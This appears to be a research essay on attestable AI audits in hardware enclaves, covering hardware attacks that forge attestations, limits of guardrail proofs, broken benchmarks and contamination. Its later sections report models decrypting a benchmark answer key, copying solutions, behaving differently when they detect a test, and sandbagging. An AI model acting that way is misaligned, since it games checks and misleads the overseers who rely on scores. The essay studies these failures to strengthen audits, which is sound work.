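*Attestable Audit* (2026), a different paper from *Attestable Audits*, goes further by assuming that the developer may supply forged or outdated reference values. One enclave builds the software and produces the reference value, and another runs audit tools on the confidential code and signs their verdicts. The reader learns the code's hash, the audit's configuration and the verdicts. The reader no longer has to trust the developer's word about its software, but still has to judge the quality of the audit tools.

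### One audit from start to finish

Suppose an auditor has 400 secret prompts that ask for help with dangerous chemistry, and a developer has a secret model. They agree that the model passes if it gives harmful answers to at most eight prompts (2 per cent).

1. They write a Plan that names the test program, the settings, the judge and its instructions, the output format and the appeal rules. Each rebuilds the program from source and gets the same measurement, P. Both sign the Plan and log its hash.
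2. The enclave starts. Each party checks the attestation document, including P and the Plan's hash, and then sends in its secret encrypted with the enclave's key.
3. The model answers the prompts and the judge labels each answer. A short piece of ordinary code lets out only a whole number from 0 to 400, whatever the judge writes.
4. The enclave reports 11 harmful answers and signs this number with the hashes of the Plan, the model and the prompts. Neither side sees the answers.

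Like the single result in *Attestable Audits*, this number can reveal only about 9 bits. Rowstron similarly limits leaks to at most 80 bits per session by allowing 40 questions with four possible answers each. Eighty bits is far too little to copy a model's weights, but even one bit can be valuable if it reveals whether a company uses a certain technique.

The model has failed, and the developer suspects that the judge flagged answers that repeated a dangerous request and then refused it. *Auditor-in-a-Box* gives a flagged party a limited time to produce evidence that clears it. The party can correct a harmless error in the data that triggered the flag, or propose a second question whose answer would show the flag was mistaken. Here the developer proposes asking, for each flagged answer, "Does it refuse without giving any instructions?" The auditor tests this wording on public examples and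 signs it.

This works only if the enclave still has the original answers. It can store them encrypted under a key that only the same program on the same chip can recover, which is how the post proposes to keep chat logs. The judge now finds that five of the 11 answers were refusals, so the corrected count is six and the model passes. A public ledger records the appeal with a short summary, along with any rejected attempts, so that others can see if a developer keeps trying new wordings.

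The post argues that incentives can resolve almost any dispute this way, because a wrongly flagged party will have evidence and a guilty one won't. This seems too optimistic. The developer in the example saw only a number and had to guess what had gone wrong, and the auditor could have refused to sign the second question. The Plan should therefore name an arbitrator or list the permitted appeal questions in advance.

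Appeals are also one-sided if only the developer can bring them. They remove false alarms from the 11 flagged answers, but nobody checks the other 389 for harmful answers. A fair Plan would let the auditor ask a second question about the unflagged answers too.

The post's developers say that appeals allow them to make the judge more sensitive, at the price of more false alarms. The price can be high when harmful answers are rare. Suppose that four of the 400 answers are really harmful, and that the judge catches 90 per cent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless ones. The expected number of flags is

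4 × 0.9 + 396 × 0.02 ≈ 11.5

About eight of these are false alarms, so a model with a harmful rate of 1 per cent would usually fail a 2 per cent limit. If the parties know the judge's error rates, they can correct the observed rate f:

(f − 0.02)/(0.9 − 0.02) = (0.0288 − 0.02)/0.88 ≈ 0.01

The correction recovers the true rate on average, but its standard error with 400 prompts is also about one percentage point. The correction works only if the judge's error rate is the same on the secret answers as on the examples used to measure it. The parties should measure that rate before they set the pass mark.

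If the developer is suspected of manipulating the judge, the parties need a record of what the judge read. Rowstron's system builds one as a chain of hashes, where q is the judge's request for data and a is the reply:

H_i = H(H_{i−1} ‖ q_i ‖ a_i)

The data's owner signs the chain, so the owner can't later deny having supplied a file with hidden instructions. The system relies on the risk of exposure to deter such an attack, but doesn't prevent it. The full record is encrypted with the owner's key, so an auditor who suspects cheating would probably need a court or a contract to get it decrypted.

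### Recurring audits of a developer's practice

Testing a finished model does not show how the developer behaves between tests. To monitor that behavior, *Auditor-in-a-Box* combines enclaves with human visits. An independent evaluator gets access to a developer's data and part of its code, works out which questions matter, and turns one of them, such as whether the developer trains on its model's chain of thought, into an automatic check. The check runs in an enclave and might release one bit a week. The evaluator returns periodically to confirm that the check is still connected to the real systems and to look for new questions.

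The visits are essential because the enclave can check only the data it receives. A developer could connect it to one training cluster and use the forbidden method on another. According to the post, an evaluator with access to the whole system can also establish that nothing else is going on. But this holds only on the day of the visit, and access to "part of its codebase" is not access to the whole system.

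Unannounced visits would help. If the evaluator has a 1 in 26 chance of coming in any given week, a developer that disconnects the check for ten weeks gets caught with probability

1 − (25/26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.32

If the developer knows the dates, it can reconnect the check beforehand.

### Who would require such proofs?

Cove's developers note that new regulation increasingly mandates audits. But an AI developer can satisfy an ordinary audit requirement without an enclave, by giving an approved firm access under a confidentiality agreement. The law would create direct demand for attestation if, for example, it required the auditor to identify the tested weights by their hash, or to give the regulator evidence that the regulator can check without trusting the auditor.

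Developers already accept embedded evaluators as an alternative. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has placed a red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses) inside Anthropic. An embedded evaluator can investigate an unexpected result, which a fixed program can't, but the public has to trust their account of what they found. An enclave is more useful for repeating a check after the evaluator leaves.

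Customers may want these proofs before regulators do. Some companies insist that an AI provider keep none of their data, which prevents the provider from spotting misuse spread over several conversations. With a jointly signed Plan, the provider could store encrypted logs and search them only for agreed kinds of misuse. The two sides can require this in a contract without waiting for a law.

Evaluators also have reason to ask for enclaves when they want to look inside a model. Tinfoil (2026) describes a design by the organisation Pour Demain that lets evaluators record and steer a model's internal activations while limiting what data they can take out. Tinfoil sells hosting for such systems, so its enthusiasm isn't independent evidence of demand.

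Governments that don't trust each other's inspectors may need these audits most. An article in Lawfare argues that all parties can inspect code down to the last byte and prove that it suits its purpose, which they can't do with a human inspector. The argument is convincing for a program that counts or compares, but weaker for a language-model judge, because both governments could read every byte of its weights and still be unable to predict its verdict on a particular document.

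According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), more than 100 researchers met in May 2026 at a workshop organised by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety to discuss how third parties can produce trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access. A regulator that wanted to require such evidence would still have to decide which hardware to accept and who keeps the reference manifest.

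## Attacks on enclave hardware and what they do to the proof

Laminator, Cove and the other enclave systems rely on the assumption that outsiders can neither see inside an enclave nor forge its signatures. Since late 2024, researchers have repeatedly shown that this assumption can fail on Intel and AMD server processors, in one case with $10 of equipment.

If an attack breaks an enclave's secrecy, the weights or the test questions leak. If it breaks the enclave's integrity, readers may accept an attestation for something that didn't happen.

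### Leaked secrets and false results

An attack that only leaks secret data doesn't make the score wrong. *SKYFALL*, for example, describes a flaw in AMD processors that lets privileged software recover data from a confidential virtual machine. A developer who used it to learn some of the auditor's questions could train its next model on them, but the current result would still be correct. The auditor would have to replace the leaked questions, though, and a developer whose weights leaked couldn't make them secret again.

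An attacker can alter an audit's result even during a genuine run. The Hacker News article *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes StackWarp, an attack discovered at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany that lets a malicious host take control of a program inside an AMD confidential virtual machine. In an audit, the host could change the count of harmful answers from 11 to 3 just before the program signs the result, and the start-up measurement would still be correct.

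A stolen attestation key is worse, because the cheat doesn't need a run at all. Suppose the auditor has published the measurement P of the test program and the hash h_T of the questions, and a reader sends the nonce n. A developer with a stolen key chooses a score, computes

d = H(h_M ‖ h_T ‖ 0.99 ‖ n)

and signs d together with P on an ordinary laptop. The certificates lead up to the manufacturer, the measurement is the approved one, and the recomputed d matches, so every check succeeds. The nonce doesn't help, since the developer can sign any nonce as soon as it arrives. The developer doesn't need the questions or a GPU, and the file behind h_M needn't even be a working model.

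With the same key, the developer can also read whatever the auditor sends, by generating an encryption key pair itself and forging the document that carries the enclave's encryption key. An attacker who can only read protected memory can still break integrity if that memory contains a signing key.

### Attacks through the memory

Intel's early enclaves on PC chips protected memory more strongly than today's servers do. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that the move to servers removed the checks against altered or outdated data and introduced deterministic encryption, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. These changes allowed the limit on encrypted memory to rise from 512 megabytes, which is too small for a large model, to a terabyte.

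BadRAM, disclosed in late 2024, used a tampered memory module to bypass AMD's SEV-SNP protections. The test rig cost $10, and an attacker might be able to overwrite protected data as well as read it, according to ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*.

Battering RAM and WireTap followed in autumn 2025. Both use an interposer, a small device that sits between the processor and a memory module. KU Leuven, where part of the Battering RAM team works, says the team's device cost less than 50 euros, and Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives a range of $50 to $1,000 for the two attacks. Both attacks worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory, so newer machines seemed safe for a while.

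TEE.fail showed in October 2025 that machines with newer DDR5 memory were vulnerable. Chuang and colleagues built the attack set-up for under $1,000 using second-hand equipment, where earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They obtained the key that certifies an Intel machine's attestation keys, even though the machine passed as fully up to date. They could then sign any SGX or TDX report, which is the worst case for an audit. They also extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD hardware. The key that signs the receipts would be an obvious target in an audit based on AIR receipts.

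They also ran a language-model application without any protection and still passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation, by presenting the attestation of a GPU in another computer. The software check that ties a GPU to its virtual machine doesn't prevent this, because an attacker who can forge the Intel attestation doesn't have to run that software.

The DDRop attack, from September 2026, costs even less. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, list $159 in parts, excluding research and labour, and say someone can install the device in minutes. On Intel TDX, the attack lets the machine's owner start any program and give it the measurement of an approved one. The researchers call it the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system (reported in The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

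TDX has an optional stronger mode that prevents DDRop from reading other virtual machines' memory, but the mode doesn't prevent the forgery. An auditor who relied on it could still send the questions to a program the developer wrote to copy them.

### Attacks from software alone

Some attacks need only control of the host's software and firmware. Fabricked, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026, lets a malicious host read and change the memory of AMD confidential virtual machines and forge their attestation reports. The attack worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. *Mior* (2026) describes another software-only attack from September with much the same results.

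Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, went after the secret behind AMD's attestation keys. AMD gives each firmware version its own key so that a flaw in an old version doesn't affect newer ones. In simplified form, the keys are linked by a hash function:

K_{v−1} = H(K_v)

Requiring a minimum firmware version should protect an auditor, because someone who breaks version 5 can compute the keys for version 4 and below, but not the key for version 6. A minimum version doesn't help on EPYC Milan, the first processor generation with SEV-SNP, because Shen and Qin obtained the root secret from which all the keys follow. A forger with this secret can claim to run the newest firmware. Auditors are safest refusing Milan chips altogether.

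| Attack | Disclosed | Hardware | Access | Cost of parts | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Late 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP | Tampered memory module | $10 | Access to protected memory |
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP (DDR4) | Device at the memory module | About $50 | Data from protected memory |
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | Intel SGX (DDR4) | Device at the memory module | Up to $1,000 | Secrets from protected memory |
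| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP (DDR5) | Device at the memory module | Under $1,000 | Intel's certification key for one machine; a program's signing keys on AMD |
| StackWarp | January 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Host software | – | Control of a program in the enclave |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Host firmware and software | – | Protected memory and forged attestations |
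| BadFuse (Shen and Qin) | May 2026 | AMD EPYC Milan | Host firmware and software | – | The root secret for attestation keys |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP (DDR5) | Device at the memory module, and host software | $159 | On TDX, protected memory and forged attestations |
| Mior | September 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Host software | – | Protected memory and forged attestations |
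| SKYFALL | 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Host software | – | Data from a confidential virtual machine |

### What Intel and AMD say

AMD and Intel both exclude physical attacks from their threat models, the lists of attackers that a product is meant to withstand. For this reason, AMD plans no mitigation for TEE.fail, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel (2025) says that TEE.fail doesn't change its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, a microcode update can't fix the memory encryption in existing processors. Both companies responded to DDRop in much the same way, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

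Some software attacks are out of scope too. AMD's *TDXRay* discusses techniques that let a host trace which parts of memory a confidential virtual machine uses. AMD regards them as known, documented and outside SEV-SNP's security guarantees.

AMD issued updates for StackWarp and Fabricked. Its response to Shen and Qin is harder to defend. They quote AMD as saying that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary on this ticket", because the attack builds on an earlier one that exploits a flaw AMD had already disclosed. But AMD introduced a separate key for each firmware version so that flaws in old versions wouldn't undermine attestations from new ones.

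Leaving out physical attacks makes sense for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, which guards its buildings and has little to gain from attacking its customer. In an audit, however, the party with the strongest reason to cheat may own the machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion as ways to get at a server. A developer that runs the audit in its own data centre already has physical access, and nobody else is there to notice an extra circuit board. Neither Intel nor AMD claims that its attestation holds in that situation.

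Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain networks, some of which accept any machine with a valid attestation, wherever it is located. An auditor who accepts a valid attestation from the developer's own server makes the same mistake. AWS Nitro avoids this problem because developers can only rent it, but everyone then has to trust AWS.

### Which faults can engineers fix?

Gloria Z wrote a post on enclaves as part of a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The post, which doesn't necessarily reflect MIRI's views, argues that the biggest problem is hardware auditability, or whether outsiders can check how a chip was designed and made.

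Outsiders can read a program's source code and rebuild it, but they can't do the same with a processor because its design, supply chain and factory are closed to them. If an inspector visits the factory, everyone else has to trust the inspector. Outsiders also can't check how the chip maker guards its signing keys. An attestation therefore replaces trust in the machine's operator with trust in the chip maker.

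Gloria Z doesn't take the long list of attacks as proof that enclaves are a dead end, and sorts the problems by what it would take to solve them:

- Software bugs, outdated firmware, and side-channel and physical attacks are hard but have known solutions. Years of testing and repair can reduce them.
- Reproducible builds, open chip designs and designs that give up speed for security are possible, but companies have to be willing to pay for them.
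- Nobody has a settled design for accounting for all the computation in a data centre, or for removing the need to trust the chip makers' keys.

An attestable audit has to prove only a single evaluation run, so it doesn't need to account for a whole data centre, which matters for a treaty on AI development. Its remaining fundamental limit is that it depends on trust in the chip makers' keys.

The Milan attack supports the argument for openness. AMD had published nothing about how the chip protects its root secret, so Shen and Qin had to work it out by reverse engineering. They also mention that after AMD published part of its firmware in 2023, another researcher found several flaws in it.

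The memory attacks fit the argument less well. Deterministic encryption was a known design choice, and an open chip with the same design would have the same weakness. Sakurai notes in *TEE Anchor* (2026) that Intel's older PC enclaves resisted this type of attack, but Intel discontinued them, partly for performance reasons. Engineers therefore know at least one remedy, but they can't add it to chips already in servers. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes.

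AMD has announced chips that won't start if they detect tampering, but they are specialised processors for uses such as defence systems, not the server chips that run confidential virtual machines. Samples aren't due until the second half of 2027, and AMD warns that tamper-resistant hardware isn't tamper-proof, according to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*.

For most audits in the next few years, who physically controls the machine is a more urgent question than whether the hardware can be audited, unless the adversary is a state that could pressure a chip maker.

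### Hosting by a third party

The obvious remedy is to run the audit on a machine that belongs to neither the developer nor anyone under its influence. Readers then need proof of where the audit ran, because the developer could otherwise run it on a server in its own laboratory and claim that the server belonged to a respected data centre.

Sakurai's system, TEE Anchor, checks each processor's unique identifier. The host signs a certificate for every processor it owns, and the Verifier compares the identifier in that certificate with the one in the attestation evidence. The comparison also catches forgeries made with a key stolen from another machine, such as a second-hand server, because the manufacturer's certificate ties each key to its own chip. In Sakurai's tests on Intel hardware, the check added about five milliseconds.

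One alternative, Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, works in a similar way but covers only Intel chips. Another is AMD's option for cloud companies to use signing keys that identify them. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025) relies on an additional security component in the host machine, which takes 300 to 550 milliseconds to respond. An industry alliance also called Proof of Cloud keeps a shared registry of processors and their locations, and its members vote on new entries. A half-second delay doesn't matter in a test that runs for hours, so an auditor should choose among these schemes by whom they require people to trust.

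Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can get at the host's own machines, so the proof is only as good as the host's guards.

A processor may also have been compromised before the host bought it. In a post on Intel's forum, *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, Elod asks what happens if someone steals a key from a processor months or years before it is installed and uses the key later. The post had no replies. Sakurai suggests that hosts take responsibility for their suppliers and reset a machine's security data when they install it. An auditor could reasonably insist on new processors bought directly from the manufacturer.

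### Inspections, revocation and updates

If the machine has to stay with the developer, the auditor can inspect it and seal the case. This should work against DDRop as published, which needs its device in the machine during the forgery. It doesn't protect against the use of a key stolen before the inspection, since the machine may look untouched and the thief can use the key elsewhere. To rule that out, the auditor would have to watch over the processor from delivery onwards.

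A manufacturer can revoke a stolen key once it knows about the theft. TEE.fail built a bot that issued fake attestations with a genuine Intel key, and Intel updated its revocation lists in November 2025 so that Verifiers would reject them. But a Verifier with an old copy of the lists, such as the sample tool that came with the bot, still accepts the fakes. If a developer steals a key for one important audit and keeps quiet, the manufacturer will probably never revoke it.

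Updates leave a similar gap. ETH Zurich told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025, eight months before the public disclosure. During that time, a Verifier that followed all the published advice had no reason to reject a vulnerable machine. Regulators should therefore have old Evidence reappraised when researchers disclose a new attack. If a transparency log shows that the Evidence existed before the disclosure, forgery is less likely, but the developer may have found the flaw earlier on its own.

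### Several manufacturers at once

Repeating the audit on different manufacturers' hardware, as Schnabl and colleagues suggest, strengthens the proof only if readers require all the attestations to agree. If they accept any one of them, the developer only has to forge the one that is easiest to forge.

Suppose the developer has a 10 per cent chance of breaking each of three types of enclave, independently of the others, and that each break gives it both the secrets and the ability to forge. A false result then needs three successful attacks, while a leak needs only one:

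false result: 0.1³ = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

leak: 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, or 27.1 per cent

Compared with a single enclave, the risk of a false result falls by a factor of 100, but the risk of a leak almost triples.

Real attacks aren't independent, because TEE.fail and DDRop affect both Intel and AMD. Suppose that half of each 10 per cent risk comes from an attack that breaks all three types at once. The chance of a false result is then about 5 per cent, half that of a single enclave, and the chance of a leak is about 19 per cent. Machines with different processors may also all use NVIDIA GPUs, so one GPU flaw could affect every run.

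Using several manufacturers' enclaves is often not worthwhile when the weights are secret, because a stolen model is a permanent loss, while the auditor can repeat a doubtful test. It works much better when there is nothing to steal. Hugenroth and colleagues propose compiling a public test program on three manufacturers' enclaves, which makes the program more trustworthy and can't leak anything secret. An auditor could also keep the secret questions in one well-guarded enclave and repeat only a public part of the test elsewhere, although the weights would still be exposed in each enclave.

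### Which adversaries the proof still stops

The proof works well when a developer is careless but nobody is trying to break the hardware. If someone loads the wrong version of the model or an old question file, the hashes won't match.

The proof also holds against a dishonest employee who can't get into the machine room, even one who administers the server, as long as the processor has no known unrepaired flaw and its firmware is current. An employee with access to the server racks could defeat it, because DDRop requires only one short visit and control of the host's software.

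A cloud operator could use any attack in the table, because it controls the building, the firmware and the software. The proof is still convincing if the operator has no stake in the score and would lose customers if it were caught. The enclave protects secrets less reliably than the score, because the operator might want to steal a rival's weights even if it doesn't care how the model performs.

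The proof fails against a developer that runs the audit on its own machine and has the equipment to attack the hardware. That equipment can be simpler than a laboratory's, since Chuang and colleagues built their device with tweezers and simple soldering irons. If an independent host runs the audit on processors it has certified, the developer has to get past the host's physical security or find an attack that works without physical access. This arrangement is good enough for many commercial audits.

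A state has more ways to attack an enclave than any developer. It can compel a cloud company to give it physical access to the machines, intercept processors before they reach the data centre, or pressure a chip maker to certify a false key. Gloria Z considers it probably unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on chip makers from one country. Matching attestations from manufacturers in rival countries would make a false result harder to produce, but each government might worry about putting its secrets on the other's hardware. This is another reason for rival states to prefer a zero-knowledge proof where one is practical.

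## Proof-of-Guardrail: what an attested run does not show

A genuine attestation can mislead even if nobody breaks the hardware, because the attested program may work poorly. AI agents are programs that let a language model carry out tasks with tools. In March 2026, Jin, Duan and colleagues described in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* how a developer can prove that a particular safety filter, or guardrail, checked an agent's answer. They also warned against advertising this as proof that the agent is safe.

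### How the proof works

A developer who runs an agent on a messaging service may claim that a filter checks everything it writes. Users can't confirm this, because the agent's prompts and set-up are trade secrets. Jin and colleagues therefore make the filter public and keep the agent secret:

1. The developer puts the public guardrail into a wrapper program, f, whose source code anyone can read. The enclave starts with f, and the hardware records its measurement, m.
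2. The developer's agent goes in afterwards as a secret input, so m doesn't cover it. All its messages and tool calls have to pass through f.
3. A user sends a request, x, and the agent produces a response, r, under the guardrail's supervision.
4. The program computes d = H(x, r) and requests an attestation document with m and d.
5. The user verifies the document like any other, against an independent build of f.

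The developer can change the agent at any time without invalidating the scheme, because only the wrapper and its filter are measured.

The prototype ran the open-source agent OpenClaw on AWS Nitro, with GPT-5.1 as its language model. The researchers altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the attestation document in 100 and the response in another 100, and verification detected every change.

Jin and colleagues tested two guardrails. Llama Guard 3, a model that labels messages as safe or unsafe, took 0.55 seconds in the enclave, compared with 0.42 outside it. Loki, which checks factual claims against the web, took 20.4 seconds instead of 16.0. Generating the responses took 25 to 38 per cent longer. The paper reports an average slowdown of 34 per cent, although the four figures in its table average 30. Signing added about a tenth of a second. The rented enclave machine cost $0.192 an hour,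 18.5 times as much as a small machine that could run the agent without an enclave, but still only about $140 a month.

### What users may wrongly conclude

Llama Guard caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe examples in the experiment, and 41 per cent of its warnings were false alarms. The unsafe messages it missed would get through with a valid proof that the filter had checked them.

The guardrail has to be public, so a dishonest developer can study it and look for ways to get harmful answers past it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial-news agent that misleads its users while presenting a genuine proof. The wrapper may also have bugs that let the unmeasured agent bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues recommend that users insist on guardrails the research community has tested, and that the wrapper accept only prompts, not executable code, from the developer.

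In the prototype, Llama Guard ran on an outside service that the enclave contacted over the internet. The attestation can show that f sent the text there and used the reply, but not which model replied. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such services. In their Telegram demonstration, d covered the response but not the request, so a developer could present an attested "no" as the answer to a different question.

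### Three links between a capability and a score

The same gap exists in evaluations. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set out two conditions for a sound test of an agent. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the capability in question. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. An audit needs one more link, from the grader's output to the published number:

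capability ⇔ completed task ⇔ reported success ⇔ published score

Attestation secures only the last link. The other two depend on how the test is designed, and a badly designed test still has a valid hash.

Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that seven failed on task validity and seven on outcome validity. One of them, τ-bench, simulates customer service. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader counts these as solved if the bookings stay unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore passes 38 per cent of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passes 35 per cent. An enclave could run the do-nothing agent and produce a valid attestation of its 38 per cent score.

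### An attested run of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was long the standard test of programming ability. It has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check whether the model's own fix works. OpenAI assembled this version in 2024 and explained why it abandoned it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

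Its engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 problems (59.4 per cent). In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation that wasn't specified in the description. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for unrequested features.

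One of these problems concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. It was ignoring type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The original programmer's fix added a function called get_annotation. The description doesn't mention that name, but the tests import the function by name and crash if it isn't there.

Suppose a model running in an enclave repairs pyreverse correctly but names its function read_hint, which the tests don't accept. The program hashes the model and the dataset, runs the tests, records a failure and signs the result. A reader who rebuilds the test program gets the right measurement, and both hashes match. If the auditor repeats the run on another manufacturer's enclave, the repair fails again. The attestation confirms that the repair failed these tests, but it doesn't show whether the tests grade repairs correctly.

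Such faults can even reverse a ranking. Suppose that the 82 faulty problems accept only a solution with the unstated details, and the other 418 are sound:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound problems solved | 400 | 370 |
| Faulty problems repaired correctly | 82 | 60 |
| Faulty problems passed | 0 | 60 |
| Correct repairs | 482 (96.4%) | 430 (86.0%) |
| Attested score | 400 (80.0%) | 430 (86.0%) |

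Model A is the better programmer, but Model B has seen the original repairs in training and remembers the names.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited it too and withdrew the advice in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated review found 200 broken tasks among the 731 public ones, and human engineers found 249. Some faults make the benchmark too hard, and others make it too easy because the tests miss incomplete repairs. Readers therefore can't correct a score by adding a fixed number of points.

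The best model had by then passed 587 tasks, or 80.3 per cent. Even on the lower count of 200 broken tasks, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Tests that miss incomplete repairs were the main fault in only about 30 of the 200. Unless the reviewers were too strict, the model presumably passed some of the others by guessing or remembering details that the tasks didn't state.

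### Questions and answers the model has seen

OpenAI also looked for contamination in SWE-bench Verified after GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its engineers considered almost impossible. In one case the model's reasoning referred to the release notes for a later version of the software. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its ID.

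A correct dataset hash confirms only that the model faced the official questions, which it may have trained on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally said that the model had trained only on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning, but the training had also included the public test puzzles. Anthropic corrected the statement and replaced a chart of public-test scores with results from a semi-private set that the model had not trained on. The scores in the first chart would have been just as misleading if an enclave had attested to them.

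A model with web access may also find the answers during the test. Claude Opus 4.6 did this on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*, the model suspected that it was taking a benchmark, worked out which one, and found and decrypted the answer key. Anthropic later marked three more answers as wrong, which lowered the best single-agent result only slightly, from 83.97 to 83.73 per cent. But the people running the test had to read the transcripts to notice. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models taking SWE-bench Pro copied solutions from the projects' change histories, which led the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis to drop the test from its rankings.

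### Models that recognise a test

Models are fairly good at telling a test from ordinary use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models transcripts of both kinds and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where the score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, and guessing would score 0.5. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit, because a model may not think about the question unless someone asks.

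The evidence is mixed on whether recognition changes behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57 and 53 per cent). peralice calls these results, which come from a single task, very tentative.

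OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found the opposite effect when they compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models often mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested, and their beliefs about the test's purpose seemed to matter most. They succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts when they guessed the purpose correctly, and in 22.8 per cent when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched the tests to real sessions only approximately.

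In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues gave 35 open models harmful requests. On average the models complied with 18.0 per cent of them. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response lowered this to 13.2 per cent, but telling them that the situation was real lowered it more, to 12.2 per cent. Models may become more careful whenever a prompt stresses that something is at stake. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1 per cent.

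Recognising a test probably distorts some results badly and others hardly at all, and nobody can tell which from the score. Anthropic's own figures don't settle this. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, where an analysis of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to an actual choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 per cent. cheema objects that the card gives little detail on how the behaviour changed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment verdict on a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

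An enclave could make it easier for a model to recognize that it is being tested. OpenAI says that capable models notice inconsistent replies from simulated tools. A test that replaces the live web with stored pages to keep secret questions from leaking gives a model more clues of this kind.

### Scores below what the model can do

In a test of dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge of chemical weapons, a low score helps the developer, so auditors should worry about scores that are too low. Deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which is sceptical of many claims about scheming AI, describes an experiment in which researchers told a model it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. The model then scored lower and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

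A developer could also train a model to do this. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform on certain tests, and a second team had to identify those. Hashes don't protect against such training, because a model trained to sandbag can be the commercial product itself, and its hash would then match on the production servers too. A developer who submits a specially cautious variant, by contrast, has to hide that it sells a different file.

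Psychologists catch some people who fake memory loss by noticing that they score worse than chance. On 500 questions with four options, guessing gives 25 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. A score below about 21.8 per cent would suggest that the respondent knows the right answers and avoids them. But a sandbagging model doesn't have to score that low. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, so this check would miss them.

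A score can also be too low because the tester didn't bring out the model's full ability. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen to work well for one model could perform near chance on another. Faulty tools also lower scores. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, 13 of the 46 tasks in the web-browser section had broken because websites had changed, and Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points.

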